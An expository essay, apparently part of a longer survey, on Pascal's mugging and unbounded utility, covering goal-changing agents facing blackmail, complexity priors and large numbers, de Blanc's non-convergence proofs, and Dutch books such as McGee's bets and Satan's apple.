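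Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On their account, an agent is irrational when it fails to take the means to a goal it has, so an agent that abandons a goal is not irrational, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about rationality in general, but it does little to protect an expected-utility maximiser from a mugger. The agent evaluates paying to keep its goals as it would any other act, using the utility function it still has when it chooses.

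### Changing goals to resist threats

Omohundro lists three cases in which an agent can serve its goals by altering them. The agent might have a goal about the contents of its own utility function. It might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use, to save storage. Or, in a case he credits to Carl Shulman, it might add a taste for costly revenge and show this to its opponents, who then have a reason to leave it alone.

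Miller and his co-authors extend the third case to blackmail. They suggest that an AI might change its utility function so that giving in to threats, including Pascal's mugging, no longer maximises utility. This is worthwhile only if the AI expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change.

The theorem about realistic agents does not rule this out, because Everitt and his co-authors assume that an agent's changes to itself cannot affect what it observes in the world. That assumption excludes a blackmailer who inspects the agent's code and goes away.

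How effective would the deterrent have to be? Suppose the paperclip maximiser expects one mugging on the terms above, with 10⁵⁸ clips at risk and a price of 1,000. If it stays as it is, it will pay and lose 1,000 clips. If it makes itself immune, it keeps them, but a genuine mugger might make the threat anyway. Call the chance of that r. The immune AI would refuse, with an expected loss of

r × 10⁻¹² × 10⁵⁸ = r × 10⁴⁶ clips.

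Under the AI's original utility function, immunity is worth having only if r is below 1,000 / 10⁴⁶, or 10⁻⁴³. No deterrent is that reliable, so the AI would rather remain vulnerable. Immunity becomes more attractive as the mugger's demands grow. If he would demand resources worth 10⁴⁵ clips, r only has to be below 10%.

The AI must also decide what counts as blackmail. Miller and his co-authors compare a negotiator who refuses to accept less than $80 of a $100 prize, one who asks for $50, and a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. Each withholds something unless the other side accepts their terms. An AI that refused all such terms could not buy the latte. They add that the AI might still want to bribe some of its enemies into an alliance.

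They also describe a stranger form of protection, which they credit to Wiblin. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents gives itself a strong, visible aversion to green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips. This is a gain by the AI's original utility function but a loss by its new one, and a mugger could now demand payment for not making green paperclips.

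An agent willing to change its goals can also be forced to change them for the worse. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. A powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new utility functions, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, and it accepted both changes voluntarily. It could have prevented this by adding a lock to the first change, an enormous penalty for any later change that its original utility function would score as a loss. It would then have refused the third AI and faced the war.

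### Selfish and impartial stakes

Selflessness removes some threats but not others, and it arguably also makes an agent easier to exploit, because a selfish agent may reach a point where more of what it wants adds little value. Another reader of *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* noted that a human brain of today's size could pass through all its possible states many times over in 3^^^3 years, and doubted that more time would matter much.

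If Pascal thought his own future could never be worth more than, say, 274 years of happy days, Bostrom's mugger could not tempt him with a longer life.

Many people value lives saved in proportion to their number, so they consider saving two thousand people twice as good as saving one thousand. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) focuses on totalism, the view that an outcome's value rises in proportion to the total value of the lives in it, without limit. If a totalist assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to a mugger saving 10¹⁸ people in return for payment, paying saves 100 people in expectation.

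A Pascalian wager doesn't need a mugger. Wilkinson describes a donor who can spend $2,000 on preventing one death from malaria or on speculative research into running blissful minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The donor gains nothing personally from either option. Wilkinson gives the research an infinite payoff, but a large enough finite one would also work. If the donation has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference, a totalist who maximises expected value should fund the research when success would create more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives as valuable as the one the donor could save.

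Wilkinson chose an example with many separate lives because some readers might think that a single life can add only so much value to the world. He has also said that he finds limited utility a little plausible for individuals, but not at all plausible in the moral case. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, draw a similar contrast but are more sceptical about the individual case. They allow that the value of extra years of happy life might be limited, though they doubt it, and they find a limit less plausible for other goods.

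"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" opens with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 chance of ten years, then a 0.999² chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so a selfish agent who values every year equally accepts them all. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below one in 10²¹, and dies that night. Bostrom's Pascal, who counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, would make the same trades.

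Suffering is a harder case for the selfish agent. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that badness has a limit, since each additional year of a bad life does not seem less bad than the one before. A selfish agent that would refuse an offer of a quadrillion happy years might still pay to avoid a tiny chance of a quadrillion years of torture. A selfless agent can ignore a threat to torture it, but a mugger can threaten to torture someone else.

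An impartial utility function can level off too. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests applying a bounded, increasing function such as the arctangent to total welfare and maximising the expected value of the result. The arctangent rises steeply at first, then flattens towards π/2 (about 1.571), and its lower limit is −π/2.

Suppose an altruist's utility is the arctangent of total welfare, measured in billions of good lives, and the world currently contains 8 billion. Its utility is then about 1.446, and even an unlimited number of additional good lives could add only 0.124. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of that gain is worth 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, while saving one person for certain adds about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, over a million times as much. Threats are slightly more effective than promises because the altruist has more utility to lose than to gain. The worst possible threat would lower its utility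 by 3.02, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ in expectation at the same probability, but saving one person for certain is still worth about 50,000 times more.

*Against difference making risk aversion* lists average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, alongside the arctangent, though averaging gives less protection. A mugger can't gain much by promising more people, since adding any number of equally happy people can only pull the average towards their level. But Wilkinson observes that a long enough blissful life can raise the average above any finite figure. In a world of 8 billion people, a mugger could promise one person 8 billion extra happy days, which would raise the average by one happy day, and he could promise more.

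An agent with no self can't be swayed by offers of its own happiness or threats of its own pain, but a mugger can still exploit it through anything else it values without limit. Bostrom's Pascal pays for more happy days of his own, while the paperclip maximiser pays without caring about itself at all. Bounding an altruist's utility with an arctangent lets it refuse a mugger without becoming selfish, but makes the value of saving a life depend on how many other people exist.

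## Finite stakes that grow faster than their improbability

Bostrom's Pascal made up his probabilities on the spot, and the mugger then promised enough happy days to outweigh the low probability. An agent with a general rule for setting its priors might be harder to exploit, if the rule lowered a promise's probability faster than a mugger could raise its payoff. Theorists usually give ideal Bayesian agents a rule that makes complicated hypotheses improbable. This rule doesn't stop the mugger, because some enormous numbers are simple to describe.

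### The complexity prior

The description length of something, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have a short description, since a program can print "0" a million times. A million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

*The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) uses K(s) for the description length of a string s. The complexity prior gives s a probability of 2 to the power of −K(s), so each extra bit halves it. In Tadaki's definition, no complete program is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. Description lengths vary with the programming language, but the shortest descriptions in an optimal language are at most a fixed number of bits longer than those in any other language (Tromp, 2026, *The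 Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*).

A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of about one in a million. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, points out that watching 20 coin tosses provides enough evidence to overcome that improbability.

A claim that is short in English may still need a long program. Yudkowsky compares two explanations of lightning, the god Thor and Maxwell's equations. Thor is easier to describe in English, but a program that simulated his mind would be much longer than one that simulated the equations. A program for a mugger with powers from outside the Matrix would have to specify the laws of the outer universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. His story therefore starts with a very low probability. But the complexity prior depends only on the length of the program, not on how long it runs or how many people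 live in the world it produces.

### Why size is cheap to describe

The number of lives in Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Mugging* uses Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

With three arrows, 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels tall. The mugger's threat, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow.

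Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) illustrates the scale with towers of tens. The number 10^^3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and printing it would take a stack of paper a thousand feet high. The digits of 10^^4 would far outnumber the atoms in the universe.

A program can compute such numbers with a few nested loops. Shawn Ligocki, who searches for long-running programs, explains the method in a comment on Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. A machine that can add can multiply by adding in a loop, and exponentiate by multiplying in a loop. Each further nested loop adds another arrow.

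Ligocki and others study Turing machines, simple models of a computer that follow a fixed list of rules. A five-rule machine that eventually stops can run for at most 47,176,870 steps. Quanta Magazine reports that one six-rule machine runs for more than 2^^^5 steps before stopping, which is more than 3^^^3. In Tromp's encoding, a five-rule machine takes 50 bits and a six-rule machine takes 60. The ten extra bits make a hypothesis 1,024 times less probable, but they raise the maximum number of steps from about 47 million to more than 3^^^3.

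Tromp also gives a 49-bit program, in a minimal language based on the lambda calculus, whose output exceeds Graham's number. The first of the 64 stages in constructing Graham's number already gives 3^^^^3. In that language, a mugger could raise his threat from one life to more than 3^^^^3 lives by adding about 49 bits to his story, which would lower its prior by a factor of roughly 560 trillion. The rest of the story, with its outer universe and magic powers, takes the same number of bits whether he threatens one person or 3^^^^3.

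### How many bits offset a stake

Suppose the probability that paying saves N lives is 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the description length of the mugger's story. Paying then saves N × 2⁻ᵇ lives in expectation. The table shows how long the story must be to reduce this number to about one.

| Lives at stake | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 60 |
| 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe | 266 |
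| 10¹⁰⁰, a googol | 332 |
| 10 to the power of a googol, a googolplex | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 3^^^3 | About 1.6 times a tower of threes one level shorter |

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky allows that an agent could turn down a mugger who offered to save only a googol lives, by arguing that his story takes more than 332 bits to specify. The exact threshold depends on the mugger's price. If $2,000 would save a life elsewhere, the five dollars he asks for is worth 1/400 of a life, and the agent should refuse only if the story takes at least 341 bits. Either figure is plausible for a story about another universe.

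The same reply fails against a googolplex. The agent would have to claim that the story takes about a googol bits to describe, which is a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Writing down a number larger than a googolplex takes far fewer bits. Tromp notes that a standard Linux calculator accepts the expression 9^9^9^99, which fully specifies such a number in eight characters, or 64 bits, although the calculator would never finish computing it.

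### Whether a quintillion days is enough

Yudkowsky used this arithmetic to criticise Bostrom's version of the mugging. He argued that 10¹⁸ happy days is too few to cause the problem, because he was willing to put the probability that a random person is a "Matrix Lord" below 1 in 10¹⁸. He wrote that a mugger needs at least two exponentiations, as in a googolplex, to outgrow a penalty that grows exponentially with description length.

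For an agent with a complexity prior, he is surely right about 10¹⁸. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text, too few to specify another universe. But the Pascal in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* has no complexity prior. He names the probability that the mugger will deliver on any promise, "however extravagantly generous", before he hears the promise. Whatever probability he named, the mugger could have promised enough days to outweigh it.

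The demand for two exponentiations concerns how fast the stake grows as its description gets longer. If a mugger writes his number out in binary, each extra digit roughly doubles the stake and halves the prior, so he gains nothing. A power such as 10ᵈ grows much faster, because he only has to write out the exponent d.

Suppose the rest of his story takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. An offer of 10¹⁰⁰ lives is then worth almost nothing, but an offer of 10⁴⁰⁰ lives is worth about 10⁹³ lives in expectation, even if the larger exponent adds another 20 bits. So if the agent knows how long the story is, a mugger can succeed with a number far smaller than a googolplex. But nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify a Matrix Lord. A googolplex is large enough whatever the answer, because a story long enough to offset it would not fit in the observable universe, even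 at one bit per atom.

### De Blanc's proof

A Bayesian agent calculates an act's expected utility by adding up contributions from all its hypotheses, so these hypotheses affect the result whether or not anyone mentions them. Adding up contributions is safe when the agent predicts what it will see, because no hypothesis can contribute more than its own probability. Contributions to expected utility have no such limit if the utility function is unbounded.

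*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) defines the largest number whose description length is at most n bits. This number grows faster than any computable function of n (one that a program can work out for every input). Its complexity prior is at least 2⁻ⁿ. If utility is the number of lives saved, the utility of saving that many lives, multiplied by the prior, grows without limit as n increases.

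De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a more general result. In his model, the environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. We can picture it as a machine with numbered buttons and a display. The agent has pressed some of the buttons, seen what they display, and is now considering an untried button, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.

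De Blanc also assumes that the agent gives each of these hypotheses at least some positive probability, and that a program can calculate this minimum from the hypothesis's position in a list of all programs. De Blanc further assumes that the agent's utility function over the numbers on the display is unbounded. For simplicity, we can assume that it is computable. The expected utility of pressing k is then the sum of p(f) × U(f(k)) over all hypotheses f.

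The proof has five steps:

1. List every program in order. Let B(x) be the largest number that any program up to position x outputs when given k, leaving out programs that never finish.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it exceeded one only finitely many times, adding a large enough constant would give a computable function F that was always above B. But there would then be a program that finds its own position in the list, p, and outputs F(p) whatever its input. B(p) is at least as large as this output, which contradicts the assumption that F is always above B.
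3. Convert each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis matches every known result. For untried buttons, it gives an output whose utility is at least as large, ignoring any minus sign, as the number that the program produces from k.
4. This conversion is mechanical, so a program can also calculate a minimum probability for each converted hypothesis. Let q(x) be 1 divided by the smallest of these minimums up to position x, rounded up. Since q is computable, B exceeds it infinitely often.
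5. Each time it does, some hypothesis has a utility of at least q(x) in size and a probability of at least 1/q(x). It therefore adds at least 1 to the sum, or subtracts at least 1.

A sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge to a finite total, so the expected utility of pressing k, or any other untried button, does not converge. Bounded utilities avoid this. If every utility lies between −M and M, the expected utility does too, because the probabilities add up to 1. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

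An agent cannot avoid this with a steeper prior of the same kind. It could give the hypothesis at position x a probability of about 1/3^^^x, but 3^^^x is computable, so B still overtakes it infinitely often. The agent would have to make the probabilities of some hypotheses fall faster than any computable function, which it can do by penalising long running times or influence over many people.

The agent faces the same problem if, instead of computing a total for each button, it compares two buttons under each hypothesis and adds up the differences. The hypotheses in de Blanc's proof give the same output for every untried button, so they cancel out. But a hypothesis needs only a few extra instructions to give the enormous output for one untried button and zero for the rest. The same proof then applies to the differences, with infinitely many large terms in favour of each button.

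The agent can't rely on these terms to cancel either, because the two sides would have to match almost perfectly, as they would with a mugger who might reward people for refusing him.

### Policies and the outside world

Most agents make more than one choice, and what they learn from one affects the next. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts, receives a perception, and acts again, without end. Its policy specifies an action after every history of actions and perceptions. Its utility function assigns a number to each endless sequence of perceptions.

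If the utility function is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, every policy's expected utility is either +∞ or undefined. If it is unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is either −∞ or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

Experience doesn't help the agent. Each troublesome environment in the proof would certainly have produced everything the agent has seen so far, so by Bayes's theorem the agent's evidence can only raise that environment's probability or leave it unchanged.

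If an AI's utility is the total number of paperclips it ever sees, its utility can't be negative. If that utility also has no upper limit, every policy has an expected utility of +∞ by de Blanc's theorem. The AI then can't rank one policy above another, just as the levelling agent in Pascal's wager couldn't rank its acts. The levelling agent could escape by placing a finite value on heaven. Ignoring infinite payoffs wouldn't help the AI, because its expected utility is infinite even if every possible outcome has a finite value.

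De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, which he describes as perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. The assumption clearly fails for selfless agents. A paperclip maximiser values clips it will never see, and Yudkowsky's mugger threatens people in a simulation that his victim will never visit.

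The 2009 theorem does not cover such agents. De Blanc says that whether their expected utilities exist depends on the utility function, and he leaves open whether his argument extends to these agents.

The extension looks fairly easy for an agent that counts paperclips. It requires a mechanical way to turn any number n into a hypothesis that fits the evidence and in which at least n paperclips exist, such as "Everything is as it seems, and a hidden factory is making n paperclips." If the agent values this world at n or more, and its prior has a computable lower bound as before, the sum again has infinitely many terms of at least 1.

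This argument has gaps. An agent might be unable to recognise paperclips in a world with unfamiliar physics, or its utility function might give no weight to clips outside the region it can affect. But most writers on Pascal's mugging imagine an agent that values every clip or life equally, wherever it is. Such an agent has no obvious protection from de Blanc's argument.

### Exploitable or unable to choose

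Bostrom's Pascal paid because he expected to gain 99 Utils. An agent with undefined expected utilities cannot make that calculation, so its decision rule doesn't determine whether it should pay the mugger. It has the same problem when no mugger is present. If every act has some chance of affecting 3^^^3 clips, a paperclip maximiser can't even rank making a clip above melting one down. A mugger's story changes the probabilities the agent assigns to some hypotheses, but this can't make its expected-utility sum converge.

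In de Blanc's model the agent cannot choose, so a mugger has no calculation to exploit. The agent's behaviour then depends on whatever rule its designer added for such cases. If it does nothing by default, a mugger gets nothing from it, but the agent is useless. If it agrees to requests by default, anyone can take its resources without making a threat.

Any agent that does act on expected utilities has to stop adding at some point. Suppose it counts only hypotheses up to a certain length, and that the following three matter most:

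| Length of hypothesis | What is at stake | Expected lives | Choice if the agent stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | Paying saves 10⁴⁰ lives | 9 × 10²¹ for paying | Pays |
| 70 bits | Refusing saves 10⁶⁰ lives | 8 × 10³⁸ for refusing | Refuses |
| 80 bits | Paying saves 10¹⁰⁰ lives | 8 × 10⁷⁵ for paying | Pays |

The longest hypothesis the agent considers outweighs all the others, so its choice depends on where it stops. Considering longer hypotheses doesn't necessarily make the choice more reliable. Andreev shows that to leave out less than 2⁻ⁿ of the total probability, an agent must include numbers that grow faster than every computable function of n.

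A mugger can exploit an agent like this. If it considers only the hypotheses it has thought of, he can add one by telling it a story. The story can be unlikely, as long as he names a number much larger than any the agent has considered as a reason to refuse.

### De Blanc's ways out

Besides giving up the assumption about perceptions, de Blanc suggests that the agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that is uncomputable or bounded.

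Limiting an agent to fewer hypotheses can make its expected utility sum converge without making the agent safe. Suppose it ignores every hypothesis longer than 1,000 bits. Only finitely many remain, so if each gives a finite utility, the expected utilities exist. But 49 bits are enough to describe a number above 3^^^^3, which leaves the mugger about 950 bits for the rest of his story. If the story fits, the agent will calculate a well-defined expected utility and hand over its money.

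An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have finite expected utilities. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. The expected utilities are finite under the sample prior in his paper, which gives the program at position i in the list a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. The millionth program takes about 20 bits to specify, so the sequence it produces has a utility of at most about 20, while the program's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

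The complexity prior would give that program a probability of around one in a million, because the probability depends on the program's length and not on its position in the list. Tadaki proves that under this prior the expected description length of a string is infinite. The expectation is still infinite for quantities that grow much more slowly, such as the logarithm of the description length. De Blanc's example therefore fails for an agent with the standard complexity prior.

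De Blanc considers a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest option, since it guarantees convergence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) builds a similar limit into a generalisation of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that weights every computable environment by its description length and maximises expected reward. The generalised agent can have other goals, but its utility function must be continuous, so any two histories that agree for long enough have almost the same utility. Since the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous utility function must have a highest and a lowest value. Utility still depends on the agent's history of actions and perceptions, not on the outside world.

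Wyeth and Hutter require continuity because a bounded utility function doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. In their example, an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. The reward never reaches 1, and every policy has a well-defined expected utility. But pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, pressing at step 1,000 gives 0.999, and never pressing gives nothing. Whenever the agent plans to press, it would do better to wait one more step.

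## Series of bets that lead to a sure loss

A mugger needs his target to give some probability to an unlikely story, but a bookmaker may not need a story at all. If an agent's utility has no upper limit, the bookmaker can offer it bets on a fair coin, describe them honestly, and still leave it worse off however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Dutch books usually exploit agents with inconsistent beliefs, such as one that bets on both a statement and its negation, but these bets work on an agent whose beliefs are consistent.

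### The St Petersburg lottery

The bets grew out of an eighteenth-century puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. A ticket pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, and in general 2ⁿ if it happens on the nth, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* works out the expected prize:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

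Yet every prize is finite. Half of all tickets yield 2, and only one in 1,024 yields more than 1,024. Daniel Bernoulli published the puzzle in 1738, with prizes in money. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25 to play.

Language models also make low bids. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play, then varied the game's length, the number of plays, and the player's wealth and job. In the original game, 26 models gave finite bids at the higher of two randomness settings, and the median was $10. But when the game stopped after 20 tosses, which makes its expected prize $21, the researchers classed 26 models as following the mathematics, typically because they bid exactly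 $21. Many models thus bid more for the shortened game, although it can never pay more than the original. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models' cautious answers resemble people's but don't come from the same way of deciding, though their labels for human-like behaviour come from earlier literature rather than from people answering the same prompts. The study does not show how a utility-maximiser would bid, since a model that bids more for the worse game is not consistently maximising any utility that increases with money. The researchers also did not offer the models a series of bets that could lead to a sure loss.

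People may bid low because extra money matters less to them as they get richer. This does not protect an agent with unbounded utility, because the bookmaker can set the prizes in units of the agent's utility. However large 2ⁿ is, some outcome is worth at least that much to the agent. The prizes, fees and losses below are in these units.

### Swapping a prize for a new ticket

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows that a ticket is worth more to such an agent than any prize it could pay. If the game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing when none landed heads, its expected prize would be n. The full game is better than this shortened version for every n, so it is worth more than any finite amount.

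Suppose the agent has a ticket and the coin first lands heads on the fourth toss, so it has won 16. The bookmaker offers a new ticket in exchange for the prize and a fee of 100. This costs the agent 116, but even a game limited to 117 tosses has an expected payout of 117, so it accepts. It will come out ahead only if the new ticket pays at least 128, which has a chance of 1 in 64. The agent would make this swap no matter how much it had won, and it will do so again after the next game. After ten swaps, it has paid 1,000 in fees and has a ticket just like the one it started with.

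This agent isn't certain to lose, because its last ticket might pay a fortune. Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which the loss is certain. The agent has a ticket whose result it doesn't know. Unless it pays the bookmaker 50 to stay away, he will tell it the result and offer it a new ticket in exchange for the old one plus 100. The agent can predict that it would accept, whatever the result, and end up with a new ticket minus 100. It prefers its present ticket minus 50, so it pays. But it could have heard the result, refused the exchange and kept its ticket without paying. Whatever the result, it is 50 worse off than it could have been.

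The agent's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if an agent would prefer one option to another after learning any possible answer to a question, it should prefer that option before learning the answer. Standard decision theory already includes the principle for questions with finitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with infinitely many, such as "On which toss did the coin first land heads?" They argue that the main reasons for accepting the finite principle, including avoiding losses like this one, support the extended principle equally well.

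### McGee's bets

McGee (1999), in *An airtight Dutch book*, constructed a series of bets in which no single bet has more than three possible results. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present it with a coin that someone tosses until it lands tails:

| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Never tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
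| Bet 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 (also +45 on toss 4) | 0 | 0 | −22 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| All bets, continuing forever | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Each bet's loss is one more than the previous bet's gain, and each gain after the first is one more than twice the loss on the same bet. Since the loss is only twice as likely as the gain, every bet has a positive expected value. An agent that takes them all loses 1 whatever happens, so the bookmaker doesn't need to toss the coin.

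An agent that stops after N bets loses 1 if the coin first lands tails before toss N, but wins 3 × 2ᴺ − 3 if it first lands tails on toss N. With ten bets, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 3,069. Together, the N bets have an expected value of 2 − 1/2ᴺ, which is always positive. Each additional bet cancels the large win and replaces it with one that is about twice as large, half as likely, and one toss later. If the bets never stop, the agent doesn't win on any toss.

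McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. Yudkowsky replied in *Trust in Bayes* that an agent can take a very large finite number of bets and refuse the rest. He compared the problem to an offer of any whole number of dollars the agent names. No number is best, but that is no reason to take nothing. Neel Krishnaswami objected in the comments that choosing by expected value serves an agent well only if the expected values of its bets add up correctly. The expected values of McGee's bets add up to 2, but the actual result is −1.

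### Agents that can bind themselves

Arntzenius and his co-authors defend unbounded utility in two ways, depending on when the agent chooses its bets. An agent that must choose them all at once should compare complete sets of bets. Taking finitely many bets is better than taking none, which is better than taking all of them. No set is best, but the agent can easily avoid the sure loss.

An agent that chooses one bet at a time may need to bind itself, which means committing irrevocably to a plan. A story illustrates this: Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve faster and faster. In the version in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and God expels Eve from Eden, a loss of 10, if she takes infinitely many. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she gains by taking each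 one, whatever she does about the others. She eats the whole apple, worth 1, and loses Eden, which leaves her 9 worse off than if she had eaten nothing.

If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. The commitment must be unbreakable because, as Jamie Dreier pointed out, if she has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, she is certain to take infinitely many. If she cannot bind herself, and her choice about one piece does not influence her choices about the others, Arntzenius and his co-authors accept that she should take every piece. On their view, she is perfectly rational and suffers only because she cannot bind herself.

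Meacham rejects this excuse, which relies on the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents unable to bind themselves. He thinks this principle fails for the same reasons as an earlier one about mixed acts, in which chance decides between options. Whether or not Eve is rational, the bookmaker takes money from any agent that cannot bind itself.

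An agent that can bind itself is also safe from the bookmaker with the lottery tickets, because it commits to keeping its ticket before it hears the result and so saves the 50. Russell and Isaacs are less impressed by an agent that merely resolves to follow its plan even after the plan starts to look bad. They argue that such an agent no longer lets decision theory guide any of its decisions except one. They also point out that an agent facing the bookmaker makes only two decisions, unlike Eve, so its loss does not depend on an endless series of options, each better than the last.

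### Unbounded preferences and other people

Russell and Isaacs work out which preferences satisfy their extended principle. There must be no infinite series of prospects that the agent considers each at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. Agents with bounded utility meet this condition, and so do some others. In one example, Maggie can stay at home, visit a park or visit an aquarium, and she prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the park. No real-valued utility function represents her preferences, but she meets the condition because, with only three outcomes, the series of doublings soon ends.

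The condition rules out preferences that seem reasonable. Arntzenius and his co-authors describe Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however slight, if the extra life was long enough. Russell and Isaacs see nothing wrong with his preferences, even though these expose him to sure losses, and say they are unsure what to conclude. *Utility need not be bounded* changes Savage's axioms of decision theory to allow unbounded utilities, and holds that arguments from St Petersburg gambles do not apply to the new system.

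A selfless agent can face a similar problem. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) adapts a proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to an altruist that cares only about the number of happy lives. Lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 and so on lives with the St Petersburg probabilities. Lotteries X and Y each create 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities, so the altruist prefers W to either. Russell links all three lotteries to the same coin tosses and adds a bonus coin, which decides which of X and Y creates a single life. The other creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If W creates 8 lives, for example, one of X and Y creates 1 and the other creates 15. Together, X and Y always create as many lives as two copies of W.

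Suppose lottery X will decide how many lives this galaxy contains, and lottery Y will do the same for a distant one. An altruist that judges each galaxy separately would give up half a life to replace X with W, and another half to replace Y with W. After both trades, the two galaxies together contain exactly as many lives as they would have anyway, so the altruist has given up one life for nothing. It could avoid the loss by comparing the combined results, but then it would have to consider what happens in places its choice does not affect.

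Limiting each person's utility does not protect an altruist that approves every bet its beneficiary would want. Arntzenius and his co-authors divide McGee's bets among infinitely many people so that nobody can lose more than 1. For example, four people share the bet that loses 4 or gains 9, so each risks 1 to win 2.25. Everyone has a favourable bet, yet the group is certain to lose. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell 2024) shows that many moral theories besides utilitarianism also face this conflict between what is better for everyone and what is sure to turn out better.

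### Bookmakers in a finite world

The sure losses depend on different combinations of assumptions:

| | Unbounded utility | Infinitely many choices | A gamble with infinitely many results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to avoid a ticket's result | Yes | No | Yes |
| McGee's bets | Yes | Yes | Only when combined |
| Satan's apple | No | Yes | No |

Bounded utility therefore protects an agent from the ticket seller and McGee's bookmaker, but not from Satan, since Eve's utility is already bounded between −10 and 1. Yudkowsky gives an example similar to Wyeth and Hutter's button, in which an agent can keep trading its payoff for a larger one the next day. The payoff always stays below 1, and an agent that never stops trading receives nothing.

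Nobody can offer infinitely many bets to an agent that is certain to face only a finite number of choices. If the bets also have finitely many outcomes, the expected value of a set of bets is the sum of their expected values. A set of favourable bets then has a positive expected value, so it cannot lose for certain.

McGee's bookmaker also has to be able to pay. If he has a trillion units, he must stop after 38 bets, because he could not cover a win on the 39th. The agent will almost certainly lose 1 unit, but it has a chance of about 1 in 275 billion of winning 825 billion. The bets are now a Pascal-style wager worth almost 2 units in expectation, rather than a Dutch book.

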